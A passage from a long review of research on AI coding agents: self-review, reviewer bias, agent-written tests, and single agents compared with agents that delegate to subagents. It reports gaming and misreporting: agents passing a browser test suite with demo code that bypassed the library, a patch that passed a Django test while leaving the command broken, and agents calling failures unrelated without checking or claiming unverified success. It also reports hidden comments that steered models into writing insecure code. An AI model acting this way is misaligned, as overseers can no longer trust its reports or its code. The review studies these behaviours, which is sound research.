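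The damage often comes from unnecessary changes. One task in aiohttp, a Python networking library, was to stop cancelled requests from releasing a connection too early. The maintainers' first solution didn't clearly distinguish between releasing a connection for reuse and closing it, and a later change had to restore that distinction. Without a warning, Opus 5 wrote the same faulty solution. With the warning, it anticipated the later fix but also made extra cleanup changes that caused tests for the original task to fail.

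In their introduction, Patel and colleagues write that popular code-review skills (packaged instructions for reviewing) did not increase the combined rate, but their results table shows gains from self-review for all three models. The appendix doesn't resolve the conflict because it contains no separate experiment with review skills, though the claim may refer to one that the paper leaves out. The introduction also attributes an 11.32-point gain for Opus 5 to proactive prompting, the warning. That figure matches the self-review row, while the warning alone gained 8.02 points. The results table is the better guide because it gives figures for each model and setting.

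The study does not compare self-review with other methods at equal cost. Self-review uses more tokens, and spending the same money on a second attempt from scratch might have helped as much.

### Agents told to look for bugs

In other benchmarks the agent knows from the start that the code is faulty. In *Active-SWE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives the files that the maintainers changed to fix a bug and must find and fix what is wrong without a bug report. Of the 400 tasks in the main test, 100 contain at least two recorded bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, resolving 20.0% of the tasks. On a subset, it resolved 26.0% without the bug report and 59.0% with it.

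Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) give no hint about location in *SWE-sweep*, published on 30 November 2026. The agent gets a whole project and up to 12 hours to fix as many bugs as it can. The 100 projects contain 4,068 known bugs, all of which maintainers later fixed, and the researchers kept only those that a careful reader could recognise from the project's own code and documentation. GPT-5.6 Sol did best with 4.7%, at a cost of $72 per project. Claude Opus 5 fixed 1.3%. (Patel and colleagues quote a best result of 9.5% for this benchmark, apparently from an earlier version.)

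On 20 of the projects, with 684 bugs, the researchers added information step by step:

| What the agent received | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| The files to change | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| The exact lines to change | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| The exact lines, with a separate run for each bug | 39.2% | 31.3% |
| The users' bug reports | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Reports and lines, with a separate run for each bug | 87.3% | 82.9% |

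The size of the project explains only part of the difficulty. Even when given the exact lines and a single bug to fix, Sol repaired only 39% of the bugs. A bug report describing what the program should have done helped far more than knowing where to look. The generator fault was similar, since the agent had just edited the relevant code and lacked only the idea that a user might pass in an input that can be read only once.

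A repair counts only if the project's whole existing test suite still passes, so one regression cancels every repair in that project. This may lower the scores of agents that edit widely. Later edits also undid repairs directly. Across the runs of four models, 28 repairs worked at some point but no longer worked by the end, and 19 runs finished with fewer bugs fixed than at their peak.

Repeated passes found more bugs, but progress was slow. On the five projects with the most bugs, one run of Luna at a high reasoning setting fixed 1.6% of the bugs. Ten runs in sequence, each starting in a fresh session from the previous run's code, fixed 3.5%. Ten independent runs from the original code fixed 4.1% between them, although someone would still have to merge their patches. In a small test, Li and colleagues found that dividing the search helped. GLM-5.2 fixed none of 20 recorded bugs in two mature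 projects when it reviewed each project as a whole, but fixed three when it reviewed a couple of files at a time.

Agents do much better when they can see the fault happen. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), fifteen agents with instructions for using a browser looked for bugs in interactive software. Grok 4.6 in Cursor passed 59.0% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5 passed 56.5%. No agent broke existing features in more than 2.5% of tasks. These tasks differ from SWE-sweep's in several ways, including the kind of software, so the higher scores can't be attributed to the browser alone.

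The search is easier in all of these experiments because the agent knows that there is something to find. SWE-Review, a benchmark from July 2026, is closer to ordinary self-review because it gives a reviewer a finished patch and tests whether it detects the remaining defects. Even there, as Patel and colleagues point out, the agent knows that its job is to look for defects. An agent in the middle of a feature has to think of looking for them, and it has to doubt code that it just wrote for what seemed like good reasons.

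### Leniency in the same conversation

That doubt is less common in the conversation that produced the code. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software issues and rate their correctness from 0 to 10. The models rated the same patch either in the conversation that had produced it or in a new one, where it was part of the user's message.

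The study measures how often the model rates a patch that passes its tests above one that fails. The model did so about 99% of the time when it gave the ratings in a fresh conversation, 92% when it gave them in a later turn of the original conversation, and 89% when it gave each rating in the same reply as the patch. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for failing patches, since ratings for passing patches hardly changed.

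The consequences were worse for security. The researchers hid instructions to write insecure code in the comments of some projects, and kept the patches in which the model followed them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch in the conversation where it had written it as in a fresh one.

Simply telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect, and longer reasoning did not consistently help. The bias was weak or absent when the code in the conversation came from another model or a person. A developer who tests a reviewer on a fixed collection of other people's code would therefore miss the problem. The models tested went up to GPT-5, so newer ones may behave differently.

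This design avoids a difficulty in the larger literature on self-preference, where a model chooses between its own work and someone else's. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Style also affects the choice. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own programs over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Haiku's in about 64% of the same cases. Haiku mostly favoured programs with written documentation, which its own usually had. After the experimenters put all the code into a uniform style, no significant self-preference remained. However, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that judges favoured their own programs more strongly when they recognised them as their own.

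### A fresh copy or a different model

If self-review suffers because the reviewer sees the conversation in which the code was written, a fresh copy of the same model may be an adequate reviewer. Xiang and colleagues compared fresh copies with a different model on 116 medium and hard competition problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions, then reviewed their own and the other's in new sessions. The reviewer couldn't run anything and had to return either the original program or a corrected one.

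| Writer | Reviewer | Solved before | Solved after | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

These are the repair and breakage rates that the two-state model requires. GPT-5.5 gained a lot from reviewing its own work, repairing 64% of its wrong drafts and breaking 7% of its right ones. Claude Opus 4.7 gained nothing from self-review, perhaps because it had already done much of the checking during its first drafts, which took more than twice as long as GPT-5.5's. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus's work, it broke 12% of the right drafts. In one of them, it replaced a working method with one that failed.

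The better reviewer was also the better programmer, so this experiment can't show that a reviewer helps because it is a different model. Opus 4.7 alone solved more problems than GPT-5.5 with Opus as its reviewer, at about half the cost per problem. In at least one repair, the reviewer only removed stray formatting that had kept the scoring software from reading the answer.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared more kinds of reviewer, but on weaker data. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean (ten programs and 20 tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. Song scored the reviewers by F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors they found.

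Opus scored 27.1% in its original conversation and 28.6% in a fresh session that saw only the text. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%. None of these differences was statistically significant. The one clear result was that a second round of review in the same conversation scored 21.7%, worse than a fresh session. On the ten programs, Opus in a fresh session scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4.

Two different reviewers found different errors. A fresh Opus and GPT-5.4, reviewing once each, together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, compared with 64 for two fresh Opus reviews. But two GPT-5.4 reviews found almost as many as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models.

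Song is the sole author and could not check the records of the same-model reviews against the models' raw output. A program matched reported errors to planted ones partly by shared keywords, but most of the Opus reviews from fresh sessions in the first run were in English, while the answer key was in Korean. The small gap between the original conversation and a fresh session is therefore weak evidence against Khullar and colleagues' findings. The two studies also measured different things, since a model can give a lenient overall verdict and still list the errors it finds.

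The case for reviewing code in a fresh session is therefore stronger than the case for using another company's model. A fresh session removes a bias that Khullar and colleagues measured on identical patches. A different model helps if it is a better reviewer, but none of these experiments separates the effect of better reviewing ability from that of a different point of view.

### Reviewers that find too much

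More reviewers don't necessarily give better reviews. *Adversarial Review* (2026) tested several arrangements on 100 real pull requests and scored how well the agents' comments matched those of human reviewers. A single reviewer had an F1 of 0.495, and two reviewers had 0.503. Agents that challenged each other's findings scored 0.533 with one set of prompts and 0.457 with another, so changing the prompts made a much larger difference than adding a second reviewer. Agreement with human comments is also an imperfect measure, because an agent's score falls when it reports a real fault that the humans missed.

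The wording of a review prompt can make false alarms more likely. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on more than 700 short programming tasks. Each task had a correct and a faulty program, and the models had to judge whether a program met the requirement. The models often rejected correct programs, and they made more wrong judgements when the prompt also asked them to explain the verdict and propose a fix.

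On the competition problems, reviewers could leave a draft unchanged only by copying it out, and Xiang and colleagues suggest having the reviewer first decide whether to change anything. Jin and Chen propose a stricter filter, which tests a suggested fix by running both the original and the revised program before accepting the reviewer's verdict.

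## Experiments on agents checking code by running it

A reviewer who only rereads a program has to predict what it will do, while running it shows what it does for the input tested. For example, if a shop's program accepts an expired discount code when run, it is faulty, even if it looked correct to the reviewer.

Running code checks it only on the inputs tried. A function that applies one of 50 discount codes to any price up to £1,000 has five million possible inputs, counting prices in pence, and 20 tests cover only 20 of them. A small set of tests is still useful because programs usually treat similar inputs alike. Many of the faults in Foresight-SWE occur where programs don't, as with the library that handled every list of fields but not a generator.

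### The oracle problem

A test also needs a right answer to compare the output with. Software engineers call the source of that answer an oracle, and the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem. A crash is almost always wrong, but whether £17.99 is the correct price after a discount depends on what the shop's owner wants. The answer can come from the owner, a written specification, a reference program or, for existing features, the program's behaviour before the change. When an agent writes its own test from the user's request, the oracle is the agent's interpretation of that request.

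Even with a sound oracle, a test can check less than its author intended. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a case in Django, a Python web framework. The task was to repair a "flush" command, which sends any waiting text to the screen at once. Qwen3-Coder-30B left the command broken and instead made every write flush automatically. Django's official test writes some text, calls flush, writes again, and then checks whether a flush happened at any point. The writes had caused one, so the test passed, although the command still did nothing. The patch also caused crashes with output objects that accept text but have no flush, which had worked before. Another small model, Devstral Small 2, repaired the command properly and also passed the test.

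### Work with and without a ready-made checker

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, compared what agents deliver when they can and can't run someone else's tests. The agent was GitHub's Copilot CLI, running on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. It received a working data table for web pages, built with the React framework, and had to rebuild it as a reusable library for another framework, Angular. The original served as a reference program, so the intended behaviour was clear.

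The researchers had 222 tests that operated the new table in a web browser and checked whether it behaved like the original. In six of the 18 runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other 12, it could run them at any time and see each test's name and result, but not its code. Half of these 12 runs included a warning to treat the tests as a development aid, not as the goal.

| Setting | Model | Tests passed in each run (of 222) | Runs that bypassed part of the library |
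|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Checker and warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Checker, no warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

Without the checker, every run produced a real but unfinished library. The agents had access to the original and were told to verify their work against it, but they relied instead on their own unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation. Those tests didn't cover the clicking and dragging a user would do. In one run, Claude considered a browser test but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic".

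With the checker, the scores were nearly perfect, except in one run where GPT-5.5 never used it. But a browser can test a library only through an application that uses it, so the agents also had to build a demo. In seven of the twelve runs, the demo contained its own copy of at least one main feature, such as sorting, while the library's version was missing or unused. The researchers confirmed this by disabling library code. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled. After the same change in a Claude run whose demo did use its library, 12 of the 29 tests failed.

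In seven of the twelve runs, the agent passed the tests without doing the task. That rate comes from one task with three runs per setting, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere. The tests could detect what the page did but not which code did it. A simple check that the demo used the library would have caught all seven cases.

### How good are the tests that agents write?

Researchers often evaluate a test suite with mutation testing. They make small changes to the code, such as turning a "less than" into a "greater than", and count how many cause a test to fail. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends this especially when one agent writes both the code and its tests, because passing tests do not prove that the suite would catch wrong code.

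On this measure, agents compare well with people. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), Claude's tests caught 75% of the changes, Cursor's 65% and Codex's 55%, compared with 57% for tests written by people. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) is harder because the agents had to write complete test suites for 165 applications from descriptions alone. The best agent's tests caught 55% of the planted faults, and four of the six agents' tests caught less than 40%. *SWE Atlas* reports that stronger models write fewer tests and target them more precisely.

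Mutation testing treats the current code as correct, so a good score doesn't show that the tests would catch a mistake the agent has already made. That requires checking whether agents that write tests produce better code. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, looked at 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files for 84% of the tasks and solved 74.4%, while GPT-5.2 wrote them for 2.4% and solved 71.8%.

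The researchers then changed the prompts. When asked to write tests, GPT-5.2 solved 359 tasks, the same number as before, although it gained 27 and lost 27 others. When told not to write any, Kimi K2 Thinking used 49% fewer input tokens and solved 13 fewer tasks. That drop in solved tasks could be due to chance, but the data also fit a true loss of up to about six percentage points. The agents could still run the project's existing tests in every setting, so the experiment measures only what new test files add. The models date from 2025. The agents used the new test files largely to see how the code behaved. The files contained more statements that print a value than assertions, which make a test fail when a value is wrong.

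Even with newer models, a pass on the agent's own test is weak evidence that the code works. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, build 73 software features in stages and ran hidden tests after each stage. The new behaviour passed the hidden tests in 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own test passing, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

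Many of these stages started from code that was already faulty, but passing self-tests were a weak sign of correctness even when the code wasn't faulty at the start. Among stages where the previous stage had passed, 70.2% were correct overall, compared with 71.3% of those where the agent's last self-test passed.

The tests may still have caught many faults earlier in the stage, since an agent tends to keep editing until its tests pass. The remaining faults are the ones its tests can't detect, so the final passing result gives almost no information about them.

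### When the code and the test share a mistake

Suppose a user wants a discount code to work through 30 June, but the agent thinks 30 June is the first day it should be invalid. The agent programs the shop that way, then writes a test that checks that the shop rejects the code on 30 June. The test passes because the agent based both the program and the test on the same misreading.

Wang and colleagues found 239 stages in which the agent started from sound code, tested every stated requirement and passed its own tests, but failed the hidden ones. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused 54% of these failures, and missed cases or partial work caused 24%. In a sample of 60, the specification stated the correct behaviour outright in 34 cases. In the other 26, the agent had to infer it from the specification or the project's existing code.

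The order in which code and tests are written also affects how well the tests detect faults. Konstantinou (2026) found in *On the risk of coding before testing* that tests written after faulty code had a fault detection rate of only 14%, significantly lower than tests written independently of it. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only 2.98% of the tests written by models that saw a buggy program failed on the buggy version and passed on the corrected one. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example in which the model treats the faulty behaviour as intended and writes a test that requires it. Coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, doesn't reveal this mistake because the test runs the faulty line.

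One remedy is to work out the expected answer from the request, without using the code. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) instructs a verifying agent to do this and to operate the product as a user would. But this new reading of the request can also be wrong. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that expected results derived from a specification improved fault detection, but people still had to check them.

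A more mechanical check for bug fixes is to run the new test on the old code. If the test passes there too, it doesn't test the bug. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) showed agents this result as they worked. The share of runs that finished on inadequate evidence was 7.8 percentage points lower than among runs given a general reminder, with no detectable loss in repair success. This check can't help with the discount code, because a test for a new feature fails on the old code whether or not the agent has understood the request.

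### What a verdict from outside adds

If an agent's own tests share its mistakes, even a very short verdict from someone else should be more useful. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested this with ten models on real Python projects, running hidden tests after each request. The agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of an unnoticed fault. Models judging finished implementations were right only 53% of the time.

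In ordinary runs, 8% to 30% of newly failing hidden tests, depending on the model, passed again after the next request. When the researchers told the agent once that verification had failed, without saying what was wrong, and let it attempt a repair, 28% to 60% passed again. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, naming the failing tests once worked about as well as three rounds of saying only that verification had failed, and more than 40% of the faults remained even after eight such rounds.

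The researchers also rejected correct work at random. The work by GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra still passed after about 98% of these needless repair rounds. In the two-state model, that is a breakage rate of about 2%, compared with at least 12% when agents reviewed their own patches in Foresight-SWE. The tasks differ, but a bare rejection may also be safer because it doesn't give the agent a list of suspected faults to edit. Repairs after genuine failures were riskier, raising the share of projects with at least one regression by 3 to 9 percentage points over 20 requests.

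### Evidence that agents don't act on

Agents also disregard results they already have. In FeatureArc, 367 stages ended with the agent's own test failing. In 321 of them, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its change or predated it, but it had checked this by running the test on the earlier code in only 23. Some of these agents were right to carry on, since 45.2% of the 367 stages passed the hidden tests.

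Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied whether agents act on evidence of a problem once they have seen it, using 102 repair tasks from ten Python projects. They introduced one of twelve faults, such as read-only source files or unreadable tests, into the agent's working environment. Eight models, from Qwen3-Coder-30B to GPT-5.6 Sol, had up to 80 steps per task. Fixed rules marked the step by which the agent had seen enough to recognise the problem. An agent could always finish by declaring its work unverified.

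Six of the faults made the repair impossible without outside help. Agents had sufficient evidence of this in 98.6% of the runs, after 7.5 steps on average, yet about a third of the runs continued to the step limit. Giving agents a tool to ask a person for help reduced that share to about 7%. Agents also made ten premature requests with it, in cases where the fault would have cleared after two failed calls.

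Another condition tested whether agents stop when there is nothing to fix. The task described a bug that the code no longer had, and the right response was to report this and change nothing. In 66% to 96% of runs, depending on the model, the agent had successfully run the relevant code before editing it, but only 10.7% of runs ended correctly.

The researchers tried reminders on Qwen3-Coder-30B, which had seldom used the help tool. When a pattern of errors suggested a lasting obstacle, the harness listed the errors and the attempted remedies and offered a form for requesting help. On 102 new tasks with five kinds of obstacle, the share of runs in which the agent asked for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. Whenever it asked, the researchers removed the obstacle and let it continue, and the share of tasks solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

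The reminders had no clear effect on unsupported claims of verification. Before any help arrived, such claims fell from 13 without the reminders to 5 with them in 510 runs. Over the complete runs, they rose from 22 to 32, which could be chance. The difference may be partly because 217 runs with the reminders resumed after help, compared with 83 without them, so more agents got far enough to claim success. The counts also depend on the judgement of a single AI assistant.

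### When the tests are wrong

Hidden tests have an oracle problem too, because the people who wrote them also had to decide what counts as correct. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, describes an audit of tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, at a time when the best model was failing 19%. The experiment on writing tests used the same benchmark, so its results may count some correct repairs as failures and understate any benefit.

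A test that rejects correct code gives an agent a false alarm, and the agent has good reason to trust it. Agents write some of these faulty tests themselves. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared more than 200,000 test files and found that agents' assertions were about as strong as people's. But agents' tests were more likely to give different results on the same code, for example because they used random numbers without fixing the starting value.

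Passing tests also doesn't guarantee that a project would accept a change. *FrontierCode 2.0*, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes by whether a maintainer would merge them. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in its comparison, which means that even the leading model failed to produce a mergeable change about half the time.

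### Projects with few tests or none

Existing tests often don't run the code that agents change. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,350 Python and 532 Java pull requests by five coding agents. Existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python, and in 64.8% of the Python requests they ran none of the changed lines. Even the lines that were run may not have been checked, because a test without assertions executes code without checking what it does, as Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) point out in *All Smoke, No Alarm*.

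The experiments with hidden tests can't show how agents perform in a project with no test suite, because researchers take most of those tests from the project's own history. Cuadron and Gupta, for instance, used only changes for which the developers had also changed the tests, and a language model wrote each request from those tests. The agents therefore received unusually precise instructions and worked in projects whose developers already cared about testing. Without a suite, an agent gets no warning when it breaks an old feature. If it writes tests for the old code, it may record existing faults as correct behaviour. Measuring how often this happens runs into the oracle problem again, because someone would have to establish the correct behaviour independently.

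## Experiments comparing a single agent with one that delegates

Delegation uses more tokens, so a better score with subagents may come from the division of labour or just from the extra tokens. Suppose a single agent scores 70% for $5, and the same agent with subagents scores 73% for $15. A user willing to pay $15 could instead tell the single agent to keep checking its work, run it three times and keep the best result, or switch to a stronger model.

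Comparing the two setups at equal cost deals with part of this problem. Researchers can give both the same budget in advance, or save the code throughout each run and compare the versions each had produced after spending the same amount. If a single agent stops at $5, the second method can't show what it would have done with another $10.

The prompt can also skew the comparison, because instructions to delegate often include advice on planning and testing that might help a single agent too. Since subagents work in parallel, an agent that delegates can finish sooner than a single agent even if it does worse at equal cost.

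### Three products with delegation on and off

Li and colleagues' October 2026 study compared Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code with subagents enabled and disabled, keeping the model, prompt and time limit the same. The table shows resolve rates on the study's 354 tasks, first without subagents, then with them.

| Benchmark and kind of task | Tasks | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | Kimi Code, Kimi K3 |
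|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: resolve one issue in an existing project | 100 | 71.0% → 71.0% | 83.0% → 59.0% | 77.0% → 59.0% |
| RepoZero: rebuild Python or C code in another language | 150 | 40.0% → 40.7% | 42.7% → 26.7% | 37.3% → 38.7% |
| NL2Repo: build a Python library from a written specification | 26 | 34.6% → 57.7% | 57.7% → 65.4% | 57.7% → 46.2% |
| ProgramBench: rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy | 50 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
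| LoopsBench: make a series of dependent changes | 28 | 21.4% → 25.0% | 7.1% → 21.4% | 25.0% → 25.0% |

Claude Code shows the sharpest contrast between benchmarks. With subagents, its resolve rate fell from 83% to 59% on SWE-bench Verified, where most fixes are short, and rose from 7.1% to 21.4% on LoopsBench, where a task can require tens of thousands of lines. The evidence for the fall is much stronger, because the number of resolved tasks dropped from 83 to 59 on SWE-bench Verified and rose only from two to six on LoopsBench.

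Li and colleagues checked their results with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that an agent solved in one mode and not the other. If subagents made no difference, each of those tasks would be equally likely to have been solved in either mode. Over all 354 tasks, the declines for Claude Code (11.9 percentage points, p = 0.0000005) and Kimi Code (5.4 points, p = 0.013) were statistically significant, but Codex's gain of 2.3 points was not (p = 0.23).

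These tests pool all five benchmarks, but the published counts allow separate tests of Claude Code's two results. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 5 tasks only with subagents and 29 only without them. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about four times in 100,000. On LoopsBench, it solved 4 tasks only with subagents and 0 only without them, a split that would occur by chance one time in eight.

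The average test pass rate gives some further support to the idea that delegation suits larger jobs. Averaged over the three products, subagents changed the pass rate by −8.3 points on RepoZero, 0.0 on NL2Repo, +1.2 on ProgramBench and +4.3 on LoopsBench. These changes rise with the amount of code a task needs, which is smallest on RepoZero and largest on LoopsBench. But there are only four benchmarks, and they differ in more than size.

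Every product used more tokens with subagents, from 1.41 to 3.31 times as many as without them. Codex, the only product that solved more tasks overall with subagents, used 24.1 million tokens per solved task with them and 7.7 million without.

Running agents in parallel didn't usually save time either. The average run was longer with subagents in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Code took 27.8 minutes with subagents and 17.5 without. In 366 cases, a product solved the same task both with and without subagents. The run with subagents was faster in 102 of these cases, and at least a fifth faster in 46.

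### Ordinary runs at equal cost

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, November 2026) tracks scores against time and spending. The researchers drew 30 tasks at random from NL2Repo and 30 from ProgramBench, with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks. They ran Codex as a single agent and with a sentence telling it that it could delegate when useful. A run ended when the agent declared the task complete, or after four hours. The researchers scored the code every five minutes during each run.

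| Benchmark | Model | Tests passed, single agent | Tests passed, with subagents | Cost, single agent | Cost, with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo | GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench | GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench | GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

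Subagents added 1.2 to 4.7 points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. More than half of the largest gain came from a single task, a program called hush, on which GPT-6.1 Sol scored 13.0% alone and 87.7% with subagents. All costs use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, so they compare how many tokens the newer models used, not what a customer would pay.

The gain from subagents disappeared at equal cost. After spending $3 on ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 67.6% alone. With subagents it was still at 0%, because no test can pass until the file that joins the modules into a program exists. The setup with subagents took the lead only after spending about four times what a single agent spends on average, and by then the single agents had usually stopped.

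When runs were compared at equal time, subagents gave an early lead on NL2Repo but not on ProgramBench. NL2Repo tests each module separately, so modules written in parallel start passing early. After five minutes, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.2% with subagents and 16.9% without them. Its average run was also about seven minutes shorter with subagents.

Two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task also differed by about 7 points on average, and repeating the comparison changed which setup won on 10 of the 30 tasks. Variation of that size can move even a 30-task average by a point or two, so the gains of 1.2 and 1.5 points could easily be noise if taken alone. The case for a small real gain is that the same setup came out ahead in all four comparisons.

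Subagents helped more on hard ProgramBench tasks than on the others. The median gain on the ten hard tasks was 2.0 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.6 with GPT-6 Sol and 8.4 with GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with 1.7, 0.6 and 1.0 on the other twenty. Gains on NL2Repo didn't follow this pattern. Lyu and colleagues suggest that subagents are useful on hard tasks partly because they run extra checks against the reference program, which NL2Repo doesn't supply.

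A smaller repetition in Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 gave similar results. On ten ProgramBench tasks, subagents raised the average score from 90.7% to 95.5% at 3.1 times the cost, and nearly all of the gain came from three hard tasks. On ten NL2Repo tasks, subagents did not improve the results.

### One instruction in place of subagents

If subagents help because they check more, a single agent that checks more should do as well. Lyu and colleagues tested this on 16 of ProgramBench's 18 hard tasks. They had read 17 of GPT-5.6 Sol's single-agent runs by hand, and in every one the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed. The checks were often too narrow. For example, while rebuilding skeema, a database tool, the agent never tested it with a database connection.

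The researchers then added what they call the probe sentence to the single agent's prompt. It told the agent to try the reference program's whole public interface before writing code, record the exact outputs, and check every recorded behaviour before finishing.

| Model | Single agent's score | Gain from subagents | Gain from the probe sentence | Added cost of subagents | Added cost of the probe sentence |
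|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 | +6.7 | +275% | +50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 | +0.8 | +291% | +5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 | −1.5 | +176% | −9% |

The probe sentence raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 6.7 points, compared with 8.8 for subagents, at a fraction of the cost. On atlas, a tool for managing database structures, a single agent stopped at 47%, but reached 75% with the probe sentence and 77% with subagents. A few tasks like this one dominate the averages. The median gain was 4.9 points from subagents and only 1.3 from the probe sentence, so on a typical hard task the sentence provided about a quarter of the benefit.

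The sentence did little for GPT-6 Sol and nothing for GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol may not need it, since it worked alone for 67 minutes on average, about twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol. The sentence also didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol on four hard tasks in dsh, an open-source harness from DeepSeek. On four hard NL2Repo tasks, which have no reference program, the researchers told the agent to check every example in the specification instead, and it scored lower on all four. With the sentence, Opus 5.5 improved from 81.7% to 91.5% on atlas, but it reached 91.1% without it when the researchers kept it working for four hours.

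Lyu and colleagues conclude that the gain from subagents shrinks as single agents learn to check their own work. The average gain on these 16 tasks did fall, from 8.8 to 6.0 to 2.8 points. But ten of the 16 are the hard tasks from the random sample, where the median gain rose with each model, from 2.0 to 8.4 points. The decline must therefore come largely from the six added tasks, including atlas, and may not hold for hard tasks in general.

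The amount of checking doesn't fully explain the results either. The researchers counted how often agents ran both programs on the same input. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the median was 15.3 such comparisons for a single agent, 17 with subagents and 23.5 with the probe sentence, yet subagents produced the largest gain. With GPT-6.1 Sol, subagents raised the median from 19 to 56, but the gain was only 2.8 points. Which behaviours an agent checks probably matters more than how many comparisons it makes.

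### Why the ProgramBench scores differ

Lyu and colleagues' single agents passed 70% to 80% of ProgramBench's tests. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code had a lower pass rate with subagents than alone (0.5% versus 1.8%), while Kimi Code (1.7% versus 1.5%) and Codex (58.3% versus 53.5%) had higher pass rates with subagents.

Claude Code and Kimi Code probably scored low because they ran out of time. The seqtk run had a 40-minute limit, and both products averaged 39 to 40 minutes on ProgramBench in both modes, so the same limit probably ended most of their runs. An unfinished program that doesn't build scores zero. The failed seqtk run still passed 21% of its tests, far above Kimi Code's average. Lyu and colleagues allowed up to four hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol took 39 minutes on average when it could decide when to stop.

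Codex averaged only 23 to 25 minutes in Li and colleagues' experiment, so the time limit explains less of its lower score. Codex ran on GPT-5.4, an older model than any in the later study, and the two studies' samples contained different shares of hard tasks.

The Claude Code and Kimi Code results on ProgramBench show that an agent with a deadline needs a working version early, whether or not it delegates. They give almost no evidence about whether delegation improves a finished program.

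### Which work to hand over

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) ran all 200 ProgramBench tasks in their own simple harness. They varied which stage the main agent delegated: planning (here, exploring the reference program before writing code), implementation, or verification. To separate the effect of the prompt from that of the subagents, they also gave a single agent the same full instructions to plan, implement and verify.

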